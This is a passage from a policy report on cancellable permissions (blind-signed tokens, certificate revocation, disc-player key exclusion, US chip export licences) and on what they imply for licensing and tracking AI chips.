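2. The issuer checks that Alice is entitled to a token, for example that she has paid. It signs by computing 7<sup>7</sup>, which leaves 28, and returns 28.
3. Alice divides by her mask: 28 / 2 = 14. The signature on token 5 is 14.
4. Later she gives a website 5 and 14. The website computes 14<sup>3</sup> = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.
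5. The website looks for 5 on its spent list, doesn't find it, adds it and lets her in. If anyone presents 5 again, the website refuses.

Bob can remove the mask because the issuer's calculation turns 2<sup>3</sup> into 2<sup>21</sup>, which leaves a remainder of 2. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28. If Bob had picked token 13 and mask 4, he would also have sent 7, so the issuer can't tell from its records which of the two tokens it signed.

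In the toy version, anyone with both tokens could multiply them together, and do the same with their signatures, to make a third valid token that the issuer never signed. Multiplying the tokens (5 × 13) leaves 32 after division by 33, and so does multiplying the signatures (14 × 7). Real schemes use far larger numbers and prevent this by signing a scrambled digest of the token.

### Privacy Pass and Apple's one-time tokens

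Three internet standards, RFCs 9576 to 9578, define Privacy Pass. The first, by Davidson and colleagues, covers the architecture, the second covers the messages between browser and website, and the third covers how tokens are issued. An attester decides whether a visitor qualifies for a token, an issuer signs it, and the website, called the origin, redeems it. The third standard, the IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols*, defines two kinds of token. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check a blind RSA token, but checking the other kind requires the issuer's private key. Persona's *Create a Privacy Pass* documents a commercial service that issues blind RSA tokens.

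Apple uses one-time tokens to control access to Private Cloud Compute, the servers it runs for harder AI requests that its phones and computers don't handle themselves. A device first proves to an identity service that Apple made it, and gets a long-lived credential specific to the device and its user. It presents this credential to a second service, which returns a batch of one-time tokens. The device then attaches one token to each request. It contacts the identity service directly, but everything else it sends in this process goes through another company's relay, which hides the device's internet address from Apple.

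Apple's tokens are single-use permissions for AI compute in daily service, though their purpose is to keep strangers off Apple's servers without identifying customers. Apple owns the servers, so a customer can't roll back any record of spent tokens. This avoids the hardest problem with chip licences. Apple can stop a device by refusing it another batch of tokens, but a device with 50 tokens left can still make 50 requests. With blind signatures, the issuer can't identify those 50 tokens to cancel them. It would have to change the signing key, which would also cancel everyone else's unused tokens.

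### When servers don't share the spent list

A large service checks tokens on many servers. If 40 servers combine their lists of spent tokens every five seconds, a cheat can copy one token and send it to all 40 between updates. Each server finds a valid signature and no record of the token on its own list, so the token works 40 times. This hardly matters for a website trying to keep out bots, but if each token allowed a week of work on an AI chip, the cheat would get 40 weeks from one token.

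A single central list would prevent this, but every request would have to wait for it, and everything would stop if it failed. Alternatively, the service could use several lists and assign each token to one of them. With ten lists, for instance, the token's last digit could determine which list to check, so every copy of a token would be checked against the same list. If one list failed, only a tenth of the tokens would be affected. STS and the firmware chip licence go further by giving each device its own list. Each token or licence names one device, and only that device's list needs to be checked.

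A service can keep its list of used tokens from growing forever by changing its signing key every month and deleting the old key's entries once it no longer accepts tokens signed with that key. If one server still accepted the old key after deleting those entries, used tokens would work there again. This is why STS had to change the key when it cleared the meters' lists.

### A quota for an anonymous user

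One-time tokens are clumsy for enforcing a quota. The IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ARC* (2026) points out that if a service allows each user 1,000 requests a day, the issuer has to sign that many tokens for each user every day. An earlier draft, *Rate-Limited Tokens* (2024), limits how many tokens a user can obtain for one website in a given period, but the user still needs a token for each visit.

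A user can present a single anonymous rate-limited credential (ARC) a fixed number of times. The credential contains a secret that the issuer never learns. For each request, the user's device picks a number between 1 and 1,000 and combines it with the secret and a label for the website and date to make a tag. It sends the tag with a proof that the number is in the permitted range and that it made the tag correctly. The proof reveals neither the number nor the secret.

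Reusing a number on the same day gives the same tag, so the website can spot a repeat by checking its list of spent tags. After 1,000 requests the user has run out of numbers until the next day, when the label changes and so do all the tags. The website can't link the tags to each other, so it can't tell whether 1,000 requests came from one user or from 1,000. As with one-time tokens, the website still needs a list of spent tags, and a cheat can exceed the quota if its servers don't share the list promptly.

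A regulator could use such credentials to cap a company's computing without learning when it runs each job. But the regulator could not easily cancel them, because it couldn't recognise that company's tags. Credentials in the ACT scheme would be easier to cancel, because the service can withhold the next one.

### Intel's paid upgrades

Intel tried selling permission to use parts of a processor through a scheme it unveiled in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon and later renamed Intel On Demand. Owners of its fourth-generation Xeon server processors could pay to activate accelerators (circuits that speed up particular kinds of work) already in the chip, according to TechSpot.

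Intel appears to have dropped the scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the project's public code repository was archived in November 2025. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* says that On Demand also covered fifth-generation Xeons but not the Xeon 6. Intel has separately discontinued some fourth-generation models, with final orders in September 2025, though its notice (Intel, 2026) doesn't mention On Demand.

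Press coverage attributes the end of Intel On Demand to customers' dislike of paying to unlock features already in the chip. About 15 years earlier, Intel had sold codes that unlocked extra memory and other features on a cheap desktop processor, and it abandoned that scheme too after an angry reception. TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement* says that buyers expect to get everything in the chip when they pay for it. On Demand shows that a major manufacturer can ship processors with features that need a licence. It is weak evidence that such licensing can resist attack, because the unlicensed processors still did ordinary work and customers who disliked the terms could do without the extras. Owners would have a much stronger reason to attack a mandatory chip licence.

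### What AI regulators could copy from the meters

STS is good evidence that an offline device can reject used permissions with very little memory. It is weaker evidence that the device can protect that memory from its owner, because people who steal electricity mostly leave the meter's memory and circuits alone. Running a wire around the meter is easier than restoring an old copy of its memory. AI chip designers hope to prevent the equivalent bypass by building the licence check into the chip, but that would push attackers towards the chip's memory and circuits.

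A regulator could usefully copy the credit balance in the old vending machines by keeping its signing key in a secure device that limits how many licences it will sign each month. A million chips on weekly licences need about 4.3 million licences a month. If the limit were 1% above that, a dishonest employee could issue about 43,000 extra licences, enough to run 10,000 unapproved chips all month. The limit would have to be tighter, or apply separately to each company, to stop a serious project.

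Utilities also compare the electricity passing through a local feeder, which might serve 30 houses, with the tokens those houses have bought. Anderson says the result is so noisy that it can only suggest where to investigate, partly because customers hoard tokens. A regulator could compare a data centre's power use with its chip licences in the same way. The comparison might be clearer for a site with one owner and thousands of identical chips, but stored licences would add noise there too.

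AI controls face a different kind of attacker from electricity meters and can tolerate less loss. Anderson thinks most people don't cheat until somebody makes it easy and safe, so a utility can concentrate on preventing fraud at scale and tolerate the rest. An AI company that controls 100,000 chips operates at scale from the start and can pay specialists to attack them. South African municipalities aim to keep their electricity losses to about 10%. If 10% of a million AI chips escaped control and one project used them all, each running at 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the project would pass the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in less than three days.

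## Cancelling certificates and keys in daily service

Unlike a prepaid electricity token, which can't be used again once a meter has accepted it, a website's certificate has to work for every visitor for weeks or months. If something goes wrong, the issuer has to cancel it, and the cancellation has to reach every visitor's browser. Issuers and browser makers have been working on this since the 1990s and now do it for hundreds of millions of certificates.

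A certificate is a file that links a web address to a public key, signed by an issuer known as a certificate authority. The site shows that it is genuine by using the matching private key. Anyone who copies that private key can impersonate the site to people whose traffic they can intercept, until the certificate expires or browsers start to reject it. Revoking a certificate doesn't change the file. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) points out that an entry on the issuer's list is the only record of the cancellation, and that if the issuer deleted the entry, the certificate would be good again. (Issuers must never do this.)

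### How a browser finds out

In the oldest method, each issuer publishes a signed list of the certificate serial numbers it has revoked, and browsers download it. Each list has an expiry date. These lists can be large. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, found that the typical certificate pointed to a 51-kilobyte list and that one list had reached 76 megabytes. *zk-X509* (2026), which proposes a way to prove identity on a blockchain using ordinary certificates, warns that the holder of a revoked certificate can replay an older list that predates the revocation but has not yet expired.

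A live query is much smaller. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser sends the issuer one certificate's serial number and gets back a signed answer, usually under a kilobyte. But the visitor has to wait for the answer, and the issuer learns which site the visitor is opening.

With stapling, the website periodically fetches the signed answer and sends it along with the certificate. The visitor doesn't wait, and the issuer learns nothing about them. However, each site's administrator has to switch stapling on, and few did. Liu, Tome and colleagues found that 3% of certificates were always served this way in March 2015. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* reports that 24% of certificates in its own survey were used on at least some sites with stapling. A stapled answer also stays valid for days, so a thief can keep sending a "good" answer obtained just before the revocation.

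Browser makers can also collect the lists and push a compressed version to every user. Google has done this for Chrome since 2013, but includes only a small selection of revocations. Firefox now receives nearly all of them through a system called CRLite.

CRLite can be small because public logs record almost every certificate, so Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can test its filter on all of them before sending it out. Schanck (2025), in *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, describes a filter with two layers. One layer flags every revoked certificate and, by chance, a small share of the good ones. The other layer records which of the flagged certificates really are revoked. In November 2024 there were about 900 million valid certificates and 8 million revoked ones. If the filter uses 6 bits per revoked certificate, it wrongly flags 1 good certificate in 64, or about 14 million. The other layer needs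 one bit for each flagged certificate, which makes

(8 million × 6) + 8 million + 14 million = 70 million bits

or just under 9 megabytes. Some issuers revoke far more often than others, and by treating each issuer separately Schanck gets the total down to 6.7 megabytes.

### When no answer arrives

Suppose a thief has copied a bank's private key and runs the wireless network in a café. When a customer opens the bank's site, the thief's computer answers with the bank's certificate. The customer's browser queries the issuer to check whether the certificate has been revoked, but the thief blocks the query. Most browsers then treat the certificate as valid, a policy known as soft-fail or failing open.

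Soft-fail catches a revoked certificate when nobody interferes with the query. *F-PKI* (2021) quotes the security engineer Adam Langley, who compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To use a stolen key, a thief usually has to sit between the victim and the real site, which is also the best place to block the query.

The strict alternative, failing closed, is to refuse the connection until an answer arrives. If an issuer's status service worked 99.9% of the time, it would be down for almost nine hours a year, and during those hours a browser with no stored answer couldn't open any site that used that issuer's certificates. An attacker could block access to a large part of the web by taking down that one service.

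Liu, Tome and colleagues nevertheless favour the strict rule. They argue that browsers can store answers, that issuers can spread them over many servers as companies already do with popular web pages, and that the owners of blocked sites would put pressure on unreliable issuers. But if only one browser maker adopted the rule, its users would think its browser was broken, because the same pages would still open in a rival's.

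As a compromise, each site could choose a stricter certificate marked "must staple", which browsers were meant to refuse unless a fresh revocation status was attached. Hardly any sites did, and Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, has rejected requests for such certificates since May 2025, according to ISRG's *Ending OCSP*.

### What happened after Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, encryption software used by a large share of web servers. An attacker could send a short message with a false length and get back up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, which might include its private key. The software kept no log of these messages, so owners couldn't tell whether anyone had taken their key. The safe response was to fix the software, get a new certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

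In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues used the Heartbleed bug as a natural experiment. They scanned the whole internet roughly weekly and picked out the certificates of the million most popular sites. To find servers that had been vulnerable before their owners fixed them, they looked for a combination of features that only OpenSSL had among common server software. This gave them 107,712 certificates whose keys might have leaked. Three weeks after the bug was announced, owners had replaced 27% of these certificates and revoked fewer than 13%.

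After Heartbleed, revocations in the sample rose from 29 a day to an average of 1,414, although one company, CloudFlare, accounted for 19,384 of the total. Netcraft's *Revoke the time is nigh* counted more than 80,000 revocations across the whole web in the first eight days. The daily rate fell every weekend. Zhang and colleagues found that 95% of the revocation lists were less than a day old when they downloaded them, so the delay came from people not requesting or processing revocations, rather than from the technology. Of the owners who replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed, 60% left the old one valid, and a fifth of those old certificates had at least two years left before they expired.

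Replacing a certificate doesn't help against a stolen key if the new certificate uses the same key. Certificates are public, so the thief can use the new one to impersonate the owner. At times before Heartbleed, about half of all replacements reused the key. Owners still reused it in 4% of the replacements they made because of Heartbleed.

Revoking a certificate achieved less than its owner probably expected, because browsers did not reliably check for revocation. Liu, Tome and colleagues built 244 test configurations, with different certificate chains, ways of checking and kinds of failure, and ran them on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. With default settings, no browser both checked every certificate and refused to connect when it couldn't get an answer. Internet Explorer came closest. Chrome mostly checked only the expensive "extended validation" certificates, Firefox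 ignored published revocation lists, and no mobile browser checked anything. On Android, the built-in browser and Chrome requested stapled answers but accepted certificates even when the answer was "revoked".

Chrome's pushed revocation list contained 41,105 of 11.5 million revocations, or about 0.35%. The team also found 4,384 certificates that named neither a revocation list nor a status service, so their issuers had no standard way to tell a browser that the certificates were revoked. Two years later, *CRLite*, by Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, reported that still no major browser fully checked for revocation.

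### Lists and short lifetimes in 2025 and 2026

Let's Encrypt switched off its live status service on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason. Google's issuer planned to do the same but postponed the shutdown to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time to stop relying on the service (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025). The live query had never given most browsers much protection, and *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) describes revocation as rarely effective in practice.

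Firefox is the exception. Mozilla's *CRLite* says that every desktop copy since version 137 checks the compressed list and updates it every 12 hours, downloading about 300 kilobytes a day. Chrome's list was about 600 kilobytes and covered some 35,000 of the four million revocations then in force. Mozilla's claim to include all revocations covers only certificates in the public logs. In Schanck's earlier trial, the filter had information on 93% of the certificates that users came across.

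Everyone else increasingly relies on certificates running out. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum (2025), where issuers and browser makers set the rules for certificates, adopted a timetable for shortening their maximum life. The dates, as Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, lists them, are:

| Certificate issued from | Longest permitted life |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
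| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

*Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) reports that 25 of the 30 issuers that took part in the vote were in favour. Let's Encrypt has gone further, and since January 2026 has offered everyone the option of certificates that last 160 hours. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) recommends them partly because revocation is unreliable. However, Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* confirms that the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days in July 2026.

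The overrun is easy to work out if the cancellation never reaches the browser. The thief can use the key until the certificate expires. Suppose each site gets a new certificate and a new key when a third of the old certificate's life is left, and the theft comes at a random moment and the issuer decides at once:

| Lifetime | Longest overrun | Average overrun | Renewals a year | Time to repair a failed renewal |
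|---|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 398 days | 265 days | 1.4 | 133 days |
| 47 days | 47 days | 31 days | 12 | 16 days |
| 160 hours | 6.7 days | 4.4 days | 82 | 53 hours |

A Firefox user could learn of the revocation within a day or two, so a complete revocation list sent to the browser can protect users sooner than even a six-day certificate. But a site can't choose its visitors' browsers, and nearly all browsers enforce expiry dates.

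The overrun can be longer when a domain changes owner, because an issuer may rely on an old proof that the applicant controls the domain. Under the old rules, that proof stayed valid for 398 days. Someone who proved control just before selling a domain could get a new certificate 398 days later and use it for another 398, a total of 796 days. *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) sets out a reduction to 10 days for these proofs, which would bring the worst case in 2029 down to 57 days. A similar problem arises when a site leaves a hosting company that obtained the certificate for it. The old host still has the key, and the site's owner often has no direct way to request revocation.

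### When a renewal fails

If automatic renewal of a six-day certificate fails on a Friday evening, the site has until late Sunday night to fix it. Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* reports that the issuer has no plan to make these certificates the default and considers them suitable for sites that have fully automated their renewals. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, from a company that sells certificate management, quotes a different concern about 47-day certificates from TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained in the vote. TWCA warned that sites that fail to automate might give up encryption altogether, since browsers show milder warnings for an unencrypted site than for an expired certificate.

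Chip licences would expire in the same way, and a failure at the regulator would prevent every chip from renewing. Suppose the signing service is down for three days, and chips normally renew when a third of their licence is left. With daily licences, every chip stops. With weekly licences, each chip has between 56 and 168 hours left when the outage begins, and about 14% run out before it ends. If the chips are working together on one training run, losing 14% of them would probably stop the whole run. Licences of 47 days would keep every chip running, but a cancelled company could keep computing for up to 47 days.

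Failing open is less risky for web browsers than for chips, because a browser's user wants the revocation check to succeed and an attacker has to get onto the network to block it. A chip's owner may want the check to fail, and can block it by unplugging the network cable.

### When the issuer has to be cancelled

A browser trusts certificates from a built-in list of issuers. In July 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and produced at least 531 false certificates, one of which covered all of Google's main addresses. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion that month and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the Google one and didn't tell the public. In August somebody used that certificate to intercept traffic in Iran, until a user there saw a warning in Chrome, which had a built-in record of the real keys for Google's sites. DigiNotar revoked the certificate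 on 29 August, 50 days after the intruder created it. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had probably received the certificate, nearly all of them in Iran.

Revoking certificates one by one couldn't fix this, because the intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's records and nobody could be sure of having a full list of the false certificates. An issuer can't revoke a certificate without knowing its serial number. Browser makers therefore removed DigiNotar from their built-in lists of trusted issuers by software update, which cancelled every certificate it had issued, including the legitimate ones.

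Many of those belonged to the Dutch government. Mozilla left these valid at the government's request, but withdrew the exception about a week later when it became clear that they weren't safe either. Microsoft held back its update in the Netherlands for a few days so that offices could replace their certificates. The Dutch state took over running DigiNotar, and the company went bankrupt before the end of September.

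DigiNotar was small enough to remove, but *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) is about issuers that are "too big to be revoked". There is similar reluctance even when an issuer only has to cancel certificates it issued by mistake. In 2020 Let's Encrypt found a fault in one of its checks and announced that it would revoke more than 3 million certificates. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) records that it revoked 1.7 million. It left the rest because their owners hadn't yet replaced them and revoking them would have broken the sites. Because these certificates had short lifetimes, they all expired within 90 days anyway. By 2026, 700 million websites depended on Let's Encrypt, according to de Wet's *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP*.

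Browser makers now sometimes phase out an issuer, as Chrome did with Entrust in 2024, by rejecting certificates issued after a certain date and accepting older ones until they expire. A dishonest issuer could backdate new certificates, so Chrome uses the time when an independent public log recorded each one. South Africa's electricity meters had no such log to expose backdated tokens.

If a regulator's signing key leaked, the regulator would face DigiNotar's problem on a larger scale, because rejecting the key would stop every lawful chip that depended on it. A public log of chip licences would help distinguish licences signed before the leak from later forgeries. The chip would have to check for proof that a licence was in the log, so it would have to trust the log's key too.

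### New discs that shut out old players

Film publishers found a way to cancel a disc player without sending it a message that its owner could block. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) protects Blu-ray discs and formerly protected HD DVDs. Each film is encrypted, and its disc carries a block of data that an approved player combines with its own secret keys to work out the disc's key.

A simple version with eight players shows how the block can leave one of them out. Arrange the players as the leaves of a tree, and give each branching point its own key. Player 3 holds four keys: its own, one shared with player 4, one shared with players 1 to 4, and one shared by all eight. As long as nobody has cheated, the publisher encrypts the disc's key once, with the key that all eight share. If hackers extract the keys from player 3, the publisher encrypts the key on new discs three times:

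- with the key for players 5 to 8
- with the key for players 1 and 2
- with player 4's own key

The other seven players can each open one of these, but player 3 can't open any. In a tree of a billion players, excluding one would take 30 encryptions. AACS uses a version that needs fewer encryptions because it has keys for groups such as "everyone except player 3". To exclude r players, it needs at most 2r − 1 encryptions, however many players there are, so excluding 1,000 would take at most 1,999, or about 32 kilobytes of encrypted keys.

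The cancellation arrives on the disc that the owner wants to watch, so the owner has no list to withhold and no query to intercept. But it applies only to new discs, because nobody can alter the block on a disc that has already left the factory. Player 3's keys will always open discs made before the change.

In the winter of 2006–07, hobbyists began extracting keys from film-playing software on ordinary PCs, which had to hold the keys in memory that the user could read. In February 2007 one of them found a key that opened every disc then on sale, because the publishers hadn't yet excluded anyone and so all the discs used the same part of the tree. The AACS licensing body responded in April by excluding the leaky software from future discs, and honest customers had to install an update to watch new films. It also demanded that websites remove the key, a string of 32 characters, but the demands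 led many people to repost it. The first films with the new block were due in shops on 22 May, but the software company SlySoft had reportedly broken them about a week earlier.

The tree worked as designed, and the excluded keys didn't open the new discs. But hackers then took a key from another player, and the publishers needed months to respond each time. The publishers could also exclude a player only after identifying it. A hacker who kept a player's keys secret and published only the keys to individual films gave them much less information to identify it with.

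A regulator could in principle license chips this way, by publishing one encrypted block a week that every approved chip could decrypt, instead of signing a separate licence for each. With a million chips and 1,000 cancelled, the block would need fewer than 2,000 encryptions. But the scheme would have the same weakness as in 2007, because anyone who extracted the keys from a single approved chip could decrypt the block and publish that week's code for all the others, whereas a signed licence that names one chip would not work on the others.

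The old discs are the closer comparison for AI models. A developer that distributes encrypted models could encrypt the next release so that a customer's machines can't decrypt it, but the customer could still run the release it already has.

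## Cases of cancelled chip export licences and divided compute quotas

Cancelling an export licence stops future deliveries but not the use of chips already delivered, just as excluding a disc player stops it from playing new discs but not old ones. Since 2024 the US government has granted, withdrawn and restored permission to sell chips to China several times, with billions of dollars at stake.

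### What an export licence permits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues export licences for advanced chips to the exporters who apply for them. Under BIS's *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses*, a licence covers only the goods, uses and parties described in the application, and the exporter must tell the buyer which licence conditions apply to the buyer. Export licences normally last four years. Under BIS's *§ 750.10 Transfers of licenses for exports*, the holder can't transfer a licence to another company without written approval, and BIS will approve only one transfer per licence.

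Each shipment is deducted from the quantity on the licence. If a licence covers 10,000 chips and the exporter ships 4,000, the exporter can ship 6,000 more. BIS's *§ 750.11 Shipping tolerances* sometimes lets exporters exceed the value on a licence, but not once they have shipped the full quantity. Exporters declare their shipments in a government system, so the government can keep its own tally. Exporters can't reset this tally to an earlier count, but it will be wrong if their declarations are inaccurate.

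BIS's *§ 750.8 Revocation or suspension of licenses* allows the bureau to revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice, and to order a shipment already on its way to turn back or unload at a port. The holder doesn't need to have broken any rule. BIS (2011) amended its regulations to clarify that it may also revoke a licence for foreign policy reasons.

A buyer can keep any chips it received before the licence was revoked. Those chips remain subject to US export rules, so the owner still needs permission to send them to another country or, in many cases, to another company in the same country. US officials can't enter a Chinese data centre to check, but they can refuse to let the owner buy more chips and can prosecute violators who come within reach of US courts.

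### Huawei and the factories in China

In May 2024 BIS revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell laptop and phone chips to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Since 2019 Huawei had been on the Entity List, a list of organisations that need a licence to receive US goods, and these licences were exceptions to a general policy of refusal. BIS revoked them a few weeks after Huawei launched a laptop with a new Intel processor. The revocation stopped further deliveries, and Intel lowered its sales expectations. It couldn't affect laptops Huawei had already sold or chips it had in stock, and a year later Huawei was selling laptops with its own processors.

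The next case involved a standing permission called "validated end-user" status, which lets suppliers ship listed goods to a trusted buyer approved by BIS without applying for a licence each time. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan had this status for their chip factories in China. In 2025 the US announced that the status would end on 31 December, about four months later. It said it would let the companies run their existing plants but not expand or upgrade them, and then gave them annual licences for 2026.

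This resembles the move to shorter website certificates, because the US can now stop supplies by not renewing a licence, and the companies have to plan around a yearly decision. The machines already in the factories stayed there, but they need a steady supply of spare parts and maintenance, so ending the supplies would gradually affect them too. Congress has considered using this dependence. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports that an earlier version of the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking tools, would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing certain machines in China, and that a later version would require them to get US permission instead. An AI chip is harder to control this way because it can run for years on only electricity and cooling.

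BIS had also extended validated end-user status to data centres to encourage the "responsible use" of advanced chips abroad (*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024). BIS abolished the data-centre version in November 2026, but the general programme continues.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay just below the US export limits, so at first it could sell the chip to China without a licence. In April 2025 the government began requiring one, which stopped sales immediately. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter, and those chips kept running after the new requirement took effect. The company wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had committed to buy.

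A few months later the US government restored the permission, but this didn't guarantee that Chinese companies would use it. Khawam (2026) recounts in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that China then told its companies not to buy the H20, officially on security grounds. He thinks China more likely wanted to protect its own chipmakers and press for better chips.

In December 2025 the US went further and agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200. The Federal Register (2026) sets out the terms, which took effect on 15 January. BIS would consider applications case by case instead of normally refusing them. Among other things, the exporter had to certify that:

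- its shipments of the product to China and Macau would be no more than half of what it shipped to customers in the United States
- the buyer would screen its own customers, to stop prohibited organisations from using the chips remotely
- an independent laboratory in the United States would test every shipment before it left

The laboratory may test a sample from each batch. Its tests can show that the chips are no faster than the application states, but not who will use them. Khawam cites CNAS researchers who pointed out that buyers could redirect the chips once they were in China. He also reports that the 50% cap would still have allowed nearly 900,000 chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

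BIS had licensed almost that many, nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had been shipped by then, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China. If each of the 880,000 chips ran at the 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second assumed in earlier examples, together they would pass the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about eight hours.

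A cancellation in May could therefore have stopped every one of these chips, whereas the government acted on the H20 after billions of dollars' worth had already left. Its legal power was just as strong in both cases, but the exporter had used more of its permission in the H20 case.

### A law to end existing licences

A one-sentence clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), a bill before Congress, would terminate every licence issued before the act becomes law for sending covered AI chips to companies from "countries of concern", including China and Russia. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) has essentially the same clause.

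The clause has no grace period. It also covers re-exports and transfers within a country, so a Chinese company could no longer rely on an old licence to pass its chips to another firm. But it doesn't require anyone to return chips or switch them off. If a company had received 3,000 chips under a licence for 10,000, the act would block the other 7,000, but the company could keep using the chips it had.

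The bill would then freeze new licences until 14 days after the administration gives Congress a national strategy on AI chips. Neither text sets a deadline for the strategy, so the freeze could last a few weeks or several years, depending largely on how quickly officials write it.

After the freeze, BIS would have to send Congress each application at least 30 days before approving it, with details of the buyer, the quantity and the conditions. The Senate text extends this notice period to 60 days for applications sent between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is often away. Under the House text, Congress could block a sale during the 30 days by passing a joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override him or her. Khawam notes that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms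 sales under a similar law, and none has blocked a sale. The Senate text keeps the waiting period but leaves out the joint resolution.

The review happens before BIS issues a licence, so it doesn't give Congress a quick way to cancel one afterwards. It would mainly make the administration defend each sale in front of Congress. For the most powerful chips, the Senate text replaces the review with a ban. BIS would have to refuse every application for a chip above a performance limit that the H200 falls below. The ban would also cover weaker chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 if they exceed a lower limit, which would make it harder to design another chip like the H20.

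In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill with few changes, together with the Chip Security Act. The final text had not appeared by 4 December, so nobody outside the negotiations could check whether the termination clause had survived. Eastland describes the ban as lasting at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues call it permanent. Both press accounts could be right if the ban has no end date but officials may redefine the banned chips after 18 months. The Senate text from April works this way, but with a delay of 24 months.

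### False buyers and diverted chips

Smugglers can use false paperwork to make it look as if no export licence is required, so they don't need to forge or reuse one. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to the Justice Department, it had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that buyers claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence, and that warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

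Prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 with sending about 400 older Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. They alleged that the group bought chips through a company that was registered as an estate agency but had never handled a property sale. Checking only whether a licence was genuine would not have caught the alleged scheme. Someone would also have had to check whether the buyer was real and whether it still had the chips.

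Acting against a suspected smuggler can take a long time. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. Lau and colleagues report that the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. BIS put the company on the Entity List roughly a year later, on 23 November 2026. The listing restricts Megaspeed's future purchases but doesn't recover any chips that may already have reached China.

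### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act is meant to reveal diversion sooner. According to Eastland, under the version agreed for the defence bill, the Commerce Department would have to require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad or to monitor the owner's inventory. The original bill, introduced in May 2025, was more specific, requiring location checks within 180 days of becoming law and ordering a study of further mechanisms, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. The study helps to explain why opponents describe the bill as a step towards an off-switch, though ordering a study does not require anyone to install one.

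A location check can rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most 2 in each direction, so the chip is within

2 × 200 = 400 km

of the server. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a Singapore server in less than 38 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. This also defeats the relay attack on attestations, because passing the nonce to a distant chip takes extra time.

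The result is only a maximum distance. Internet traffic rarely travels in a straight line, and if a chip in Malaysia takes 40 milliseconds to reply because of a poor connection, the server can't rule out that the chip is in Shanghai. A stolen signing key is a more serious problem, because the chip's owner could put the key on an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would send quick, correctly signed replies while the chip ran in China.

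A chip that doesn't respond might be in China, broken or switched off. The regulator can send an inspector or block the owner's next purchase, but it could stop the chip from working only if the chip held an allowance that runs out.

Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. This weakens that argument. But the customers who install the software want to keep buying from Nvidia, so the requirement doesn't show that the software would work against an owner who tried to falsify a chip's location.

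### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company that could not have bought a chip can still use it remotely while the chip stays where its export licence allows. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips while Chinese companies rented computing time in data centres there. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology.

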